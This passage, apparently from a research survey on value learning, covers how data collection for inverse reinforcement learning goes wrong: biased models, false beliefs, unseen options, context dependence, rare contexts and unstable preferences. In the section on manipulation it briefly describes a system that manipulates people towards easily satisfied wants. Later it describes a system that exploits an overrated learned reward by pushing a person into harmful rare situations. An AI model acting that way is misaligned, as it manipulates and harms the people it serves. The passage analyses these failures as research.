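Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred rewards, and π* and π̃ are the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction of it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each action curves as the reward changes. The condition is roughly that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further never makes that action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that a simple navigation problem violates this condition, but many common biases do not.

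For example, suppose the library is worth 1.54 more than home to the student and her discount factor is 0.5, but the researcher assumes 0.9. The student sets out from home 68% of the time. In this two-place world, the log-odds of setting out equal the discount factor times the library's extra value, which gives 0.77. The researcher divides 0.77 by 0.9 and estimates the extra value at 0.86, a little over half the true value. The divergence is 0.038 and c is about 0.054 for rewards between 0 and 1.54, so the formula limits the error to 1.18, compared with an actual error of 0.68.

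Hong and colleagues also tested ten people, who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred location of the pad fell steadily as the assumed model moved from an ideal pilot towards these players. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the players' own recorded behaviour. Nobody has a comparably good model of how people act on their values.

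The alternative is to learn the planner from data. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, which concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. The more recent *Supervised Reward Inference* still needs, for some kinds of behaviour, training demonstrations from people who act in the same way as those it will later interpret. A collector could approximate this with a calibration set, by giving some participants tasks with a known goal and recording how they pursue it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also tries to estimate biases, which standard IRL would treat as random noise.

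*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with preference data for training language models, varies β, the assumed reliability of a choice, from one response to the next. Lowering β for a whole question because it invites bias would also discount the answers of people who avoided the bias. A dataset of comparisons therefore has to keep the full text of every option, so that β can be set for each response. The paper also cites a finding by Chan and colleagues that a biased person can reveal her reward better than a perfectly rational one, provided the researcher knows the bias.

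### What the person believed

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds strong cards and must call or fold against Bob. She may call because she wants his money and thinks she is ahead, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks, from his confident play, that she is behind. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand. If we assume she acts sensibly on her beliefs, we could tell which one she has from a record of whether she expected to win.

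False beliefs also cause errors that are harder to notice. *Data for IRL* gives the example of a person who takes a longer route because she doesn't know about a shortcut. A system that assumes she knows about it will infer that something along the longer route is rewarding, and observing more trips would only make the system more confident. The same can happen with a false belief about any part of the environment except the place where the person starts.

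People can also be wrong about risk. Hong and colleagues simulated travellers who underestimated how often they would slip off course. These travellers tended to head for a distant goal even when a safe stopping place was much closer. A system that assumed they knew the odds would infer that they valued the goal highly. To catch such errors, the collector has to record both the traveller's estimate of the risk and the true figure.

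### Which options the person saw

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she never notices the cheaper, fuller one in dull packaging. A system that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the choice set C contains only the pack she noticed, the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues gives that pack a probability of 1, whatever the reward. Her purchase is therefore no evidence of which pack she prefers, though the wrong choice set makes it look like strong evidence.

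Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations where a person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava and a system misjudged which routes she could have taken. The typical error was harmless, with a median loss of zero in all five classes they tested. But the mean loss varied widely:

| Was the best route open to the person? | Routes the system assumed | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
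| Yes | Some of hers missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All of hers, and some extra | 0.228 |
| No | Some of hers missing, some extra | 2.059 |

Reaching the goal was worth 2, so the mean loss in the last row was about as large as the loss from missing the goal. The mean was this high because of a few extreme cases, the worst with a loss of almost 25. In these cases the person picked the best of several bad routes, but her pick was the worst route on the system's list, so the system could infer that she wanted to take long routes through lava.

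Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, which makes the worst class less likely. This is sensible for someone who inherits a dataset without a list of options, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the assumed set was already too large. Their choice sets were mostly random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. When they simulated a more natural bias, a person who considered only routes ending at the goal, the loss was 0.666. Logging the options on offer and asking which ones the person noticed is better than guessing which ones they considered.

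### How far ahead the person was planning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies people who share one reward function but plan over different, unknown horizons. The rank test for two discount factors assumed both were known. If the assumed factors are wrong, there may be no reward function that fits the observed choices, which would reveal the mistake, but there may also be exactly one that fits and is false.

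This happened in their toy domain, where people trade the chance of a reward against its size. With data from two people, every combination of discount factors the researchers tried had a matching reward function that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions worked poorly on new tasks, with errors above 0.5 on the researchers' measure. Each additional person adds more equations than unknowns, and with a third person, only the true discount factors fitted. The same was true with three people in two other domains.

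Relying on this for human values would be rash, because Yao and colleagues had exact policies and everyone in their data wanted the same thing. They mention health apps in which users choose a goal of less than a year, one to two years or more than two years. A data collector could ask a similar question once per goal to get a rough horizon directly.

### What came before and after

A missing fact about the state can mislead a system, as the missing key did in *Data for IRL*. If the student goes home to fetch her library card and the record doesn't show whether she has it, a system may infer that she likes going home before studying. A collector can look for such gaps by checking whether earlier events help predict the next action once the recorded state is known. If they do, the recorded state is probably missing something. This check misses relevant facts that leave no trace in earlier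 events.

Records can also stop too soon to show what a person was aiming for. A log of the student's week that ends on Thursday includes her evenings of revision but not the exam she was revising for. A record should therefore be long enough to cover the longest plan that matters for its purpose. A full week's log covers the exam but gives little evidence of why she chose her degree.

### Norms, temptation and manipulation

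Even someone who has true beliefs and knows all her options may act against her values. *Data for IRL* treats norms, temptation and manipulation as confounders, meaning outside influences on behaviour that a system may mistake for values.

Comparing a person's choices across situations can help identify the influence of norms. If the student visits her grandmother only when relatives are likely to ask about it, she may be following a family norm. But values also depend on context, and she may care more about her family when they are together, so somebody still has to ask her why she visits. Questions about temptation could be modelled on those that Dück and colleagues asked about each desire.

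Manipulation is harder, partly because the victim may not notice it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like them. The advertisements may have changed what rational people want, or they may have overridden people's behaviour without changing their wants. The purchases fit both readings. A system that gives even a small probability to the first may score best by pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. Applying this definition requires knowing her reward function, so it can't be used to detect manipulation from behaviour alone. The definition also counts failing to make a person perfectly rational as overriding her.

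A collector can at least log what people saw before they chose, especially anything shown by the system that will learn from the data. Long sequences also help. *Data for IRL* describes a normally peaceful person who becomes aggressive after taking a drug. A record that begins after the dose would make aggression look like one of her values.

### Social media feeds as a real case

Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement treat behaviour as a direct sign of what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown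 each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. A browser extension hid the tweets during collection. Users then rated each tweet in random order, without being told which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but valued its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that checked only the overall average would have concluded that users' behaviour matched their stated preferences, and missed the conflict between the two over political tweets.

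Stated preferences also had problems. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 survey.

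Later studies asked users to do more than rate posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults gave more coins to high-quality news sources but didn't necessarily engage with them more. The feeds they put together had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from their own interview to the baseline by 48% to 29%. For a feed built from a structured form, the split was 33% to 28%, which was not a significant difference. The way researchers ask people about their preferences may therefore matter as much as whether they ask.

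### A sample record

Here is one choice from the student's week, recorded in full. The details beyond those already given are invented.

| Field | Entry | Cost of collecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and time | Declined a paid shift, Wednesday 14:10 | Almost nothing if an app logs it |
| Options offered | Five hours today for £60, or the same on Saturday | Little, if someone stores the whole offer |
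| Options noticed | Today's shift, her grandmother, revision; not Saturday's shift | One question, asked soon after the choice |
| Beliefs | Expects another offer next week; in fact there is none | One question, plus the work of finding out the truth |
| Planning horizon | Thinking about Friday's exam | One question for each goal |
| State | Two chapters unread, £40 in the bank | Calendar and bank access, with consent; someone must decide which facts matter |
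| Before and after | Monday morning to the exam result | Storage, continued participation and more intrusion into her life |
| Pressures | Promised to visit; her mother reminded her | One question, with a risk of embarrassed or polite answers |
| Messages shown | One notification from the shift app | Cheap for the app's owner; outsiders need something like a browser extension |
| Later view | Would decline again | A second contact, and some people won't reply |

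The last answer may also be one she made up on the spot, which a single record can't reveal.

Answering the questions is likely to be the largest burden on participants. Milli and colleagues asked each person for at least ten judgements on each of about twenty tweets, or about 200 answers, and couldn't rule out that fatigue had affected the results. With five questions about each choice, a participant would reach 200 answers after 40 choices. Dück and colleagues recorded about 35 desires per person in a week, so asking five questions about each would take about 175 answers.

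It is probably better to log the automatic fields for every choice and ask the questions about only a random sample. The sample has to be random because people may be most willing to explain the choices they're proud of. If the student overlooked an available option in a fifth of the sampled choices, they probably did the same in a similar share of the others.

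## Choosing which situations to sample

A random sample of the choices the student made in one exam week can represent the rest of that week, but not a week without an exam or one in which her grandmother is ill. The situations a collector needs to record depend on how values vary from one situation to another.

### Two senses of context dependence

In a new context, different values may become relevant, or the same values may count for more or less. Both possibilities fit into a weighted sum:

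$$r(x,c) = \sum_k w_k(c)\, g_k(x,c)$$

Here x is an option, c is the context, g_k measures how well the option serves value k, and w_k is the weight of that value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who call g the *grounding* of the values, use the same weighted sum but with weights that don't change with the context.

Context can change which values a choice affects or how much weight a person gives them, and the two cases call for different data. Suppose a student gives up a shift on Wednesday to visit her grandmother, and later chooses between two revision timetables. Neither timetable affects her grandmother, so both score the same on family, and her choice between them can't show how much she cares about it. Her weights may not have changed since Wednesday. If they haven't, a single reward function can cover both choices, and the collector only has to include situations that put each value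 at stake. But if family has a weight of 2 in ordinary weeks and 1 in exam weeks, no fixed set of weights describes her.

Psychologists who follow Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values treat values as broad goals that hold across situations. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, accept this but note that people express the same value differently in different places. Their example is environmental protection, which people in Brazil associate with saving water and people in the UK with recycling. Data on recycling alone would therefore underestimate how much Brazilians care about the environment.

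Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that general values alone are not enough to understand people's decisions or to build software that acts on their values. They propose Axies, a method in which people and AI software work together to identify the values specific to one context. Two smaller studies fit this view. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people judging AI in research work repeatedly named values tied to that work, such as scientific integrity, as well as general ones such as respect. In *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021), a preliminary study, the same people ranked values in general and for health apps. Their general rankings fell into three types and their health rankings into two, and only the themes of security and success appeared in both.

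The best numbers come from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They then chose realistic questions, such as a dilemma about family duties, and ranked the values that mattered for answering each one. For any two values a participant ranked for a question, their questionnaire gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

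That is a poor result for questionnaires, though part of it may be measurement error. A language model translated the participants' own value terms into Schwartz's categories, and any noise in that step or in the rankings pulls the figure towards 50%. The differences between topics are clearer. For questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received more emphasis than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). For questions about personal life choices, self-direction received much more emphasis than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). Either sense of context dependence could produce this reversal. People may give conformity less weight when they plan their own lives, or self-direction may be at stake more often in such questions. To distinguish these explanations, a collector would need questions from the two topics that match in how much conformity and self-direction are at stake.

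### Presentation is part of the context

People's choices can also depend on whether they read or hear the options. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each exchange had two candidate responses. One group of raters read the responses and another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words, with about nine ratings per response in each group. The two groups preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 exchanges.

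Averages over nine raters contain some noise, so two groups of readers would also have disagreed at times, but noise doesn't explain the whole pattern. The winner flipped in 68% of the 40 exchanges where the final prompt made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Length also raised ratings less among listeners than among readers. The effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt, so there was no general shift towards one kind of response that a collector could subtract afterwards.

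Audio also covers more than one context, because the choice of voice affects judgments. Listeners declared a winner at smaller rating differences than readers did, and a more expressive voice closed about 61% of that gap. The study used American raters, harmless topics and text originally written for reading, so the 53% figure may not hold for natural speech. The findings are still a good reason to record how each option was presented and to collect some data in the form the finished system will use.

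### When the reward changes with the environment

Context dependence undermines the remedy for ambiguous rewards, since the bus strike could identify the student's reward only if it left that reward unchanged.

When the two environments shared one reward function, they gave four independent numbers for four rewards. Only three were needed, because adding a constant to every reward makes no difference. If each context has its own reward function, the same four numbers have to determine eight rewards. Setting aside one constant per context still leaves six, two more than the numbers can determine. A third context adds four rewards but only two numbers, so further contexts widen the gap.

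The remaining number, how often the student leaves the library, can be used to check whether a single reward explains her behavior both before and during the strike. If she sets out for the library half the time during the strike and her reward hasn't changed, the formula predicts that she will leave the library only about once in 2,000 steps, because she couldn't get back. If she still leaves one time in five, no single reward explains her behavior in both periods. The check can't identify the cause, which may be that her values changed or that she hadn't heard about the strike.

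### Ways to model context

There are four common ways to allow for changing values, and each needs different data.

| Model | What it assumes | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each context | Contexts have clear labels | At least two suitable environments within every context | Too few records in each context |
| A shared reward plus a context part | Context changes only a limited part of the reward | The same people in several contexts | The shared part reflects whichever contexts dominate the sample |
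| Context as an input | The recorded features include everything that matters | Similar choices with the context varied and written down | A feature is missing, or the model ignores the context |
| Meta-learning | New contexts resemble earlier ones | Demonstrations from many related contexts; labels are optional | It mistakes a new kind of context for a familiar one |

Learning a separate reward for each context is the safest choice in principle, but it takes a great deal of data. Within each context, the collector has to find circumstances that vary without changing people's values, such as a strike in one exam week and none in another. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) reduces the data needed by treating the reward in each task as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the demonstrations together. The estimate for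 a task with few records can then use data from the other tasks. But if behaviour doesn't determine some part of the reward in any task, the estimate of that part comes from the researcher's prior.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf point out that the same mathematics covers one person doing several tasks and several people doing one task. This is convenient for modelling, but differences between people can be confounded with differences between contexts in the data. Suppose a dataset contains a student only in exam weeks and her flatmate only in ordinary weeks. A difference between their inferred rewards could come from the people or from the weeks, and it is impossible to determine which from that dataset alone. Data collectors therefore need to observe at least some people in several contexts.

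A model that adds a context-specific part to a shared reward must limit what the context can change. Otherwise any shared reward fits the data, because the context parts can make up the difference. Amin and colleagues avoided this problem in their repeated tasks by assuming that the researcher already knew the part that changed. With real values, a researcher might instead assume that an exam changes only the weights of family and achievement. Even then, the shared part depends on the mix of situations sampled if the model treats it as an average. If the student's family weight is 2 in ordinary weeks and 1 in exam weeks, the average is 1.5 when the sample is split equally and 1.9 when nine out of ten weeks are ordinary.

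The third option puts the context into the reward function as an input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show what such a model can get wrong. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two options when the context is uncertain, Δ_z the difference in context z, and p(z) the chance of that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. Then

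$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z)-\hat p(z)|$$

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context.

Suppose the student asks an assistant how to spend Thursday, without mentioning her exam. Revision beats a film by 2 in exam weeks and loses by 1 in other weeks, and 20% of such requests come from exam weeks, so the true average difference is −0.4. The assistant estimates the differences as 1.5 and −1 but believes that 40% of requests come from exam weeks, so its average is 0. The first sum, from errors in the estimated differences, is 0.1, and the second, from the wrong share of exam weeks, is 0.5. The error can therefore be at most 0.6, and it is actually 0.4. In a case like this, adding a field to the record for whether it is an exam week would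 help more than collecting many extra comparisons.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test whether models use the context they are given. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts, so that the better response depended on the context. For example, an essay defending pineapple on pizza should stress nutrition for a nutrition class and sales for a business competition. Without the context, every model picked the preferred response close to 50% of the time. When given a one-sentence criterion as context, the reward model they started from scored 86.7%, and training it on such pairs raised its score to 98.5%.

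These figures are probably too optimistic for human values, because each context was written to settle the question. On a separate dataset not designed for this test, the trained model reached 78.7%. The paired design is still worth copying with human participants, because asking about the same options in two contexts gives much more direct evidence about the effect of context than asking about different options in each.

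Collectors can also ask people directly which values apply in which contexts. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes a "moral graph", in which nodes are values and links record broad agreement that one value is wiser than another in a particular context.

Meta-learning goes further and infers the context from behaviour. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) write the reward as r(s,a,m), a function of the state s, the action a and a hidden context m. They train on unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks. For a new task, the method estimates m from a single demonstration and uses that estimate in the reward function. A learner could fit the data without using m, so they also maximise the *mutual information* between m and behaviour, which measures how much the behaviour reveals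 about m.

In one of their simulations, a point had to move around a barrier to reach a goal that differed from task to task. The researchers gave their method one demonstration with a new goal, then moved the barrier and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Their method scored −9.04, against −5.37 for an expert (higher is better). A standard method with no context variable scored −29.07, because it had learned an average reward over all the goals. A value learner that pools a student's exam weeks with ordinary weeks could make the same mistake and learn average preferences that fit neither kind of week.

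Yu and colleagues assume that the context changes the reward but not the results of actions. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows tasks to differ in both. This is closer to ordinary life, where an exam changes what the student wants and also makes the café close early. One demonstration is enough for a new context only because the model has already learned from earlier demonstrations how tasks vary, so someone still has to collect demonstrations from many contexts for training.

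### How many contexts a dataset can cover

Suppose a data collector describes each situation by five attributes: who is present, how urgent the choice is, how much money is involved, how tired the person is and where she is. If each attribute has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Estimating the weight of one value separately in each combination means estimating 1,024 weights.

Assumptions about how the attributes combine greatly reduce this number. In an additive model, each attribute raises or lowers the weight by a fixed amount, whatever the other attributes are. This model needs one baseline and three numbers for each attribute, or 1 + 5 × 3 = 16. Allowing every pair of attributes to interact adds ten pairs with 3 × 3 numbers each, which makes 106. Including triples brings the total to 376. For ten values, each total is ten times as large.

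If the additive model is right, sixteen contexts are enough. A standard experimental design chooses them so that, for any two attributes, each pair of levels appears exactly once. But the model has sixteen parameters, so it would fit sixteen contexts perfectly even if it were wrong, and the collector would get no warning. For example, being tired may matter little to the student on most days, and so may being with family, but being tired with family the night before an exam may matter a great deal. An additive model can't represent that, and a model that includes interactions between pairs of attributes captures only part of it. Additional contexts are therefore useful both for fitting richer models and for testing simpler ones.

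Rare contexts cause a separate problem. If a context makes up 0.1% of life, the chance that 1,000 random draws all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the collector needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

draws. One record is hardly enough to learn from, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 15,700. Nor are rare contexts rare as a group. If 200 different contexts each make up 0.1% of life, they account for a fifth of it, and 1,000 draws will miss about 74 of them.

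These figures are for independent draws. If a phone logs 3,000 of the student's choices in one month, the log probably includes one exam and no funerals. At the eight prompts a day that Dück and colleagues used, sampling 3,000 separate moments would take 54 participant-weeks, preferably spread over many people and seasons.

### Random, stratified and active sampling

Sampling random moments from ordinary life is the only one of these methods that both finds contexts nobody thought of and directly estimates how common they are. It can also test whether a list of contexts is complete. If none of 1,000 random moments falls outside the list, we can be 95% confident that the missing contexts make up less than 0.3% of life. But most of the sampled moments will be situations the model already predicts well.

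In *stratified* sampling, the collector divides situations into groups and fixes the number of records for each. In a sample of 1,000 records, random sampling would yield about one from a context that makes up 0.1% of life. Setting aside 50 records for that context leaves 950 for everything else, which increases the standard error of estimates about the other contexts by less than 3%. To estimate averages over the whole of life, the analyst must count each record from the rare context as 0.02 of a record and each of the others as about 1.05. A dataset should store each record's chance of being sampled so that later users can make this correction.

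Stratifying also requires the collector to know the groups beforehand and to reach people in them. Asking the student to imagine her grandmother falling ill is quicker than waiting for it to happen, but the described situation may differ from the one she would face. A sensible compromise is to use described situations for the rare groups, and to compare responses to descriptions with real behaviour in a common group, where both are easy to collect.

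*Active* sampling chooses the next situation based on the data so far, usually where the model is least certain. The designed payments of Amin and colleagues applied the same idea to rewards. Broukhim and colleagues offer a simple, related method for deciding how many people should judge each prompt. An AI model first scores both responses. If its scores differ by more than 9 points out of 100 for audio, or 23 for text, the prompt gets two human raters; otherwise it gets three. A single rater matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of the prompts with the widest gaps, but on only 49–52% of those with the narrowest.

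Active sampling can miss situations where the model is confident but wrong. A model that has seen the student revise in every exam week so far will confidently predict that she'd revise in the next one, even if her grandmother were in hospital, so active sampling would never select that situation to ask her about. A fixed share of the samples should therefore be chosen at random, perhaps a fifth, though the right share depends on how much harm missing a context would do.

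Participants can also choose the situations themselves. Yao and colleagues offered them questions from 15 topics and more than 100 subtopics, and kept a question only if the participant rated it at least 4 on each of importance, cultural distinctiveness and plausibility. This revealed differences that a list of topics would have hidden. For example, the four communities chose questions about arts and traditions about equally often, but tended to choose different questions within that topic. The share of questions chosen from each topic shows what people consider revealing, which can differ from what occurs often. An earlier step removed questions about rare and unusual situations, so the method doesn't cover those.

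### Why low average error doesn't protect rare contexts

A model's average error counts each context in proportion to how common it is in the data. If a context makes up 0.1% of the data, a model that is wrong every time in that context loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy, which is easy to miss.

This does little harm while the model only predicts. It becomes dangerous when a system acts on the learned reward, because the system can change how often each context occurs. Suppose the student works through the night on 0.1% of her evenings. Working through the night has a true value of −8 to her, but the few records look like enthusiasm and the model learns +2. The model is exactly right about every other kind of evening, the best of which is worth 1. Its average error over the data is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. A system that arranged her evenings to maximise the learned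 reward would have her work through every night. Its *regret*, or shortfall from the best it could have done, would be 9 per evening.

In general, if p(c) is how common a context was in the data and q(c) how common it becomes once the system acts, then

$$\text{average error under } q \;\le\; \max_c \frac{q(c)}{p(c)} \times \text{average error under } p$$

In the example the ratio is 1,000, and the error grows by exactly that factor. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in that context from the average error alone, the average would have to be below 0.0001. Collecting fifty records from the context itself would be a much easier way to find the mistake.

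A system that maximises a learned model of human values favours whatever the model overrates, and the model is most likely to overrate things where it has few records. Data collectors should therefore sample more heavily from contexts that the system could bring about and from those where mistakes would do serious harm. Limiting the system to contexts that are common in the data also works, but it makes the system less useful.

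### Testing on contexts left out of training

The usual random split of records into training and test sets makes the test too easy when values depend on context, because records from the same context, such as one exam week, end up in both sets. A *held-out-context* test sets aside all the records from certain contexts and trains on records from the others. It then compares accuracy on the held-out contexts with accuracy on unseen records from the training contexts, to measure how much accuracy falls in a new context.

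The difficulty of the test depends on which situations the collector holds out. Holding out one combination of familiar attributes, such as an urgent choice at home with family, tests whether the effects combine as the model assumes. Holding out every situation that involves family is a much harder test, because an additive model has no data on that level of the attribute and so no basis for a prediction. The second test is more realistic if the system will encounter situations its designers didn't list.

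The test needs enough records and enough contexts. At an accuracy of around 70%, comparing 100 held-out records with 100 ordinary ones gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a drop of ten points could easily be chance. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to 3.2 points. But adding records from one context provides little information about others. A model that passes in all 20 randomly chosen contexts could still fail in up to 14% of all contexts, at 95% confidence. Results should be reported separately for each context, since an average over held-out contexts can hide a failure.

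Simulations by Yu and colleagues show why a test should also let the system act. In the original maze, their method and a rival adapted from imitation learning both reproduced the demonstrations and scored almost the same (−7.37 and −7.66). After the barrier moved, a new policy trained on what the rival had learned scored −29.72, far below the score for their method, because the rival had not learned where the point was supposed to go.

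A quick check before choosing situations can show whether the model uses context at all. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer poor responses, which should have reversed the models' choices. On one benchmark, one version of Llama 3 still matched the ordinary preferences 86.5% of the time. The model trained on reversed pairs matched them 29.3% of the time, which is better but far from a full reversal.

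### Auditing which values a dataset mentions

A held-out test can't reveal that a value is missing from both the training and test data. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) developed an audit for this in *Value Imprint*. They compiled seven groups of values from the literature on ethics and related fields. Five annotators labelled 6,501 texts from a dataset of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on that full dataset and two others, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. In a human check of 500 of its labels, 84% were correct.

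| Value group | Anthropic, labelled by hand | Anthropic, preferred responses | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

About eight of the 19,578 texts in WebGPT were classified under justice and rights. Obi and colleagues argue that even an accurate classifier can find too few examples to cover what a value involves. Eight texts couldn't represent privacy, fair trials, animal welfare and compensation for past wrongs, let alone each in different contexts.

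The exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. The classifier was trained only on Anthropic's data, and its error rate is many times larger than the smallest shares. It did worse on well-being and empathy than on other groups. Each text also received only one label, so the audit counts a text in which justice conflicts with loyalty under one of them and doesn't record the conflict.

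A more basic limitation is that people can discuss a value without it influencing anyone's choice. In Anthropic's data, the preferred and rejected responses had almost the same profile of values, with justice and rights at 1.76% in both. The classifier read at most 128 word fragments of each text, so it may often have missed the final response, where the two versions differ. In PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects, Yao and colleagues found that 11.4% of people's explanations for their preferences mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

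An audit for value learning should therefore count, for each context, the choices in which the options differ on a value. Ten values form 45 pairs that can conflict, which gives 675 combinations across 15 topics. At 30 choices for each combination, full coverage would take about 20,000 choices, or fewer if some choices involve several conflicts at once. The audit should also record whether an option serves or harms a value, as Scharfbillig and colleagues did when they labelled whether political texts presented a value as attained or constrained. A simple count of mentions would treat a policy described as a threat to freedom as the same evidence as one described as a defence of it.

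## Repeating questions to separate settled values from passing answers

Covering every conflict between values helps only if the answers reflect views that people hold. Suppose 100 people say which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and 60 choose patient A. Those 60 may firmly favour A while the other 40 firmly favour B, or nobody may have a firm view and each person would choose A 60% of the time. Asking everyone again can distinguish the two cases. Nobody changes their answer in the first case, but about 48 people do in the second, because each has a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 chance of giving two different answers.

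If people hold firm but opposing views, a system needs to learn who holds which. But if nobody has a firm view, a model that learns each person's choice from a single answer has mostly learned random variation. *Response instability* is how often a person answers the same question differently on another occasion, and *value drift* is a lasting change in what someone values. Either can make a second answer differ from the first, so data collectors need a way to tell them apart.

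### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues had little relation to their answers to the same questions months earlier. Many respondents apparently had no view to measure. Researchers call answers given without a view *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise later research showing that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option changes the results dramatically. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes when a question is new to them.

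The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have *constructed preferences*, which they work out when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. People choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", and they sometimes choose one option but rate another higher. If the student has just spoken to her grandmother, she may say that she would turn down another shift to visit. If she has just checked her bank balance, she may say that she would take the shift. Both answers are sincere, and together they show that family and money matter to her, but neither is a fixed ranking of the two.

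The Bradley–Terry model treats all such variation as noise around a stable score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But the model would also produce a score for someone whose answers depend on how the question is worded, and a system should not act on that score.

### Two studies of kidney allocation

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions included features such as the years of life each patient would gain. Study One also used past crimes and drinking, while Study Two used time on the waiting list and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, with the patients' positions and the order of the features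 shuffled. The researchers intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion.

The results cover only the people who gave at least 300 answers, who were 19 of the 30 recruited for Study One and 52 of the 82 recruited for Study Two. The researchers measured instability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differed from that person's most common answer. In Study Two, instability was 0.4–1.0% for the easy pairs and 12.1–14.2% for the controversial ones. Only one of the supposedly controversial pairs in Study One really divided opinion, and its instability was 10.3%. The abstract gives 10–18% for controversial pairs, somewhat higher than these detailed results. Only five of the 52 people in Study Two never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

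Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people in Study Two took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). Answers to controversial pairs were less stable when the choice was close for that person. The researchers measured closeness as the gap between the two patients' scores in a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's answers. The correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43. This is a problem for anyone collecting such data, because close choices also best show how someone trades one value against another.

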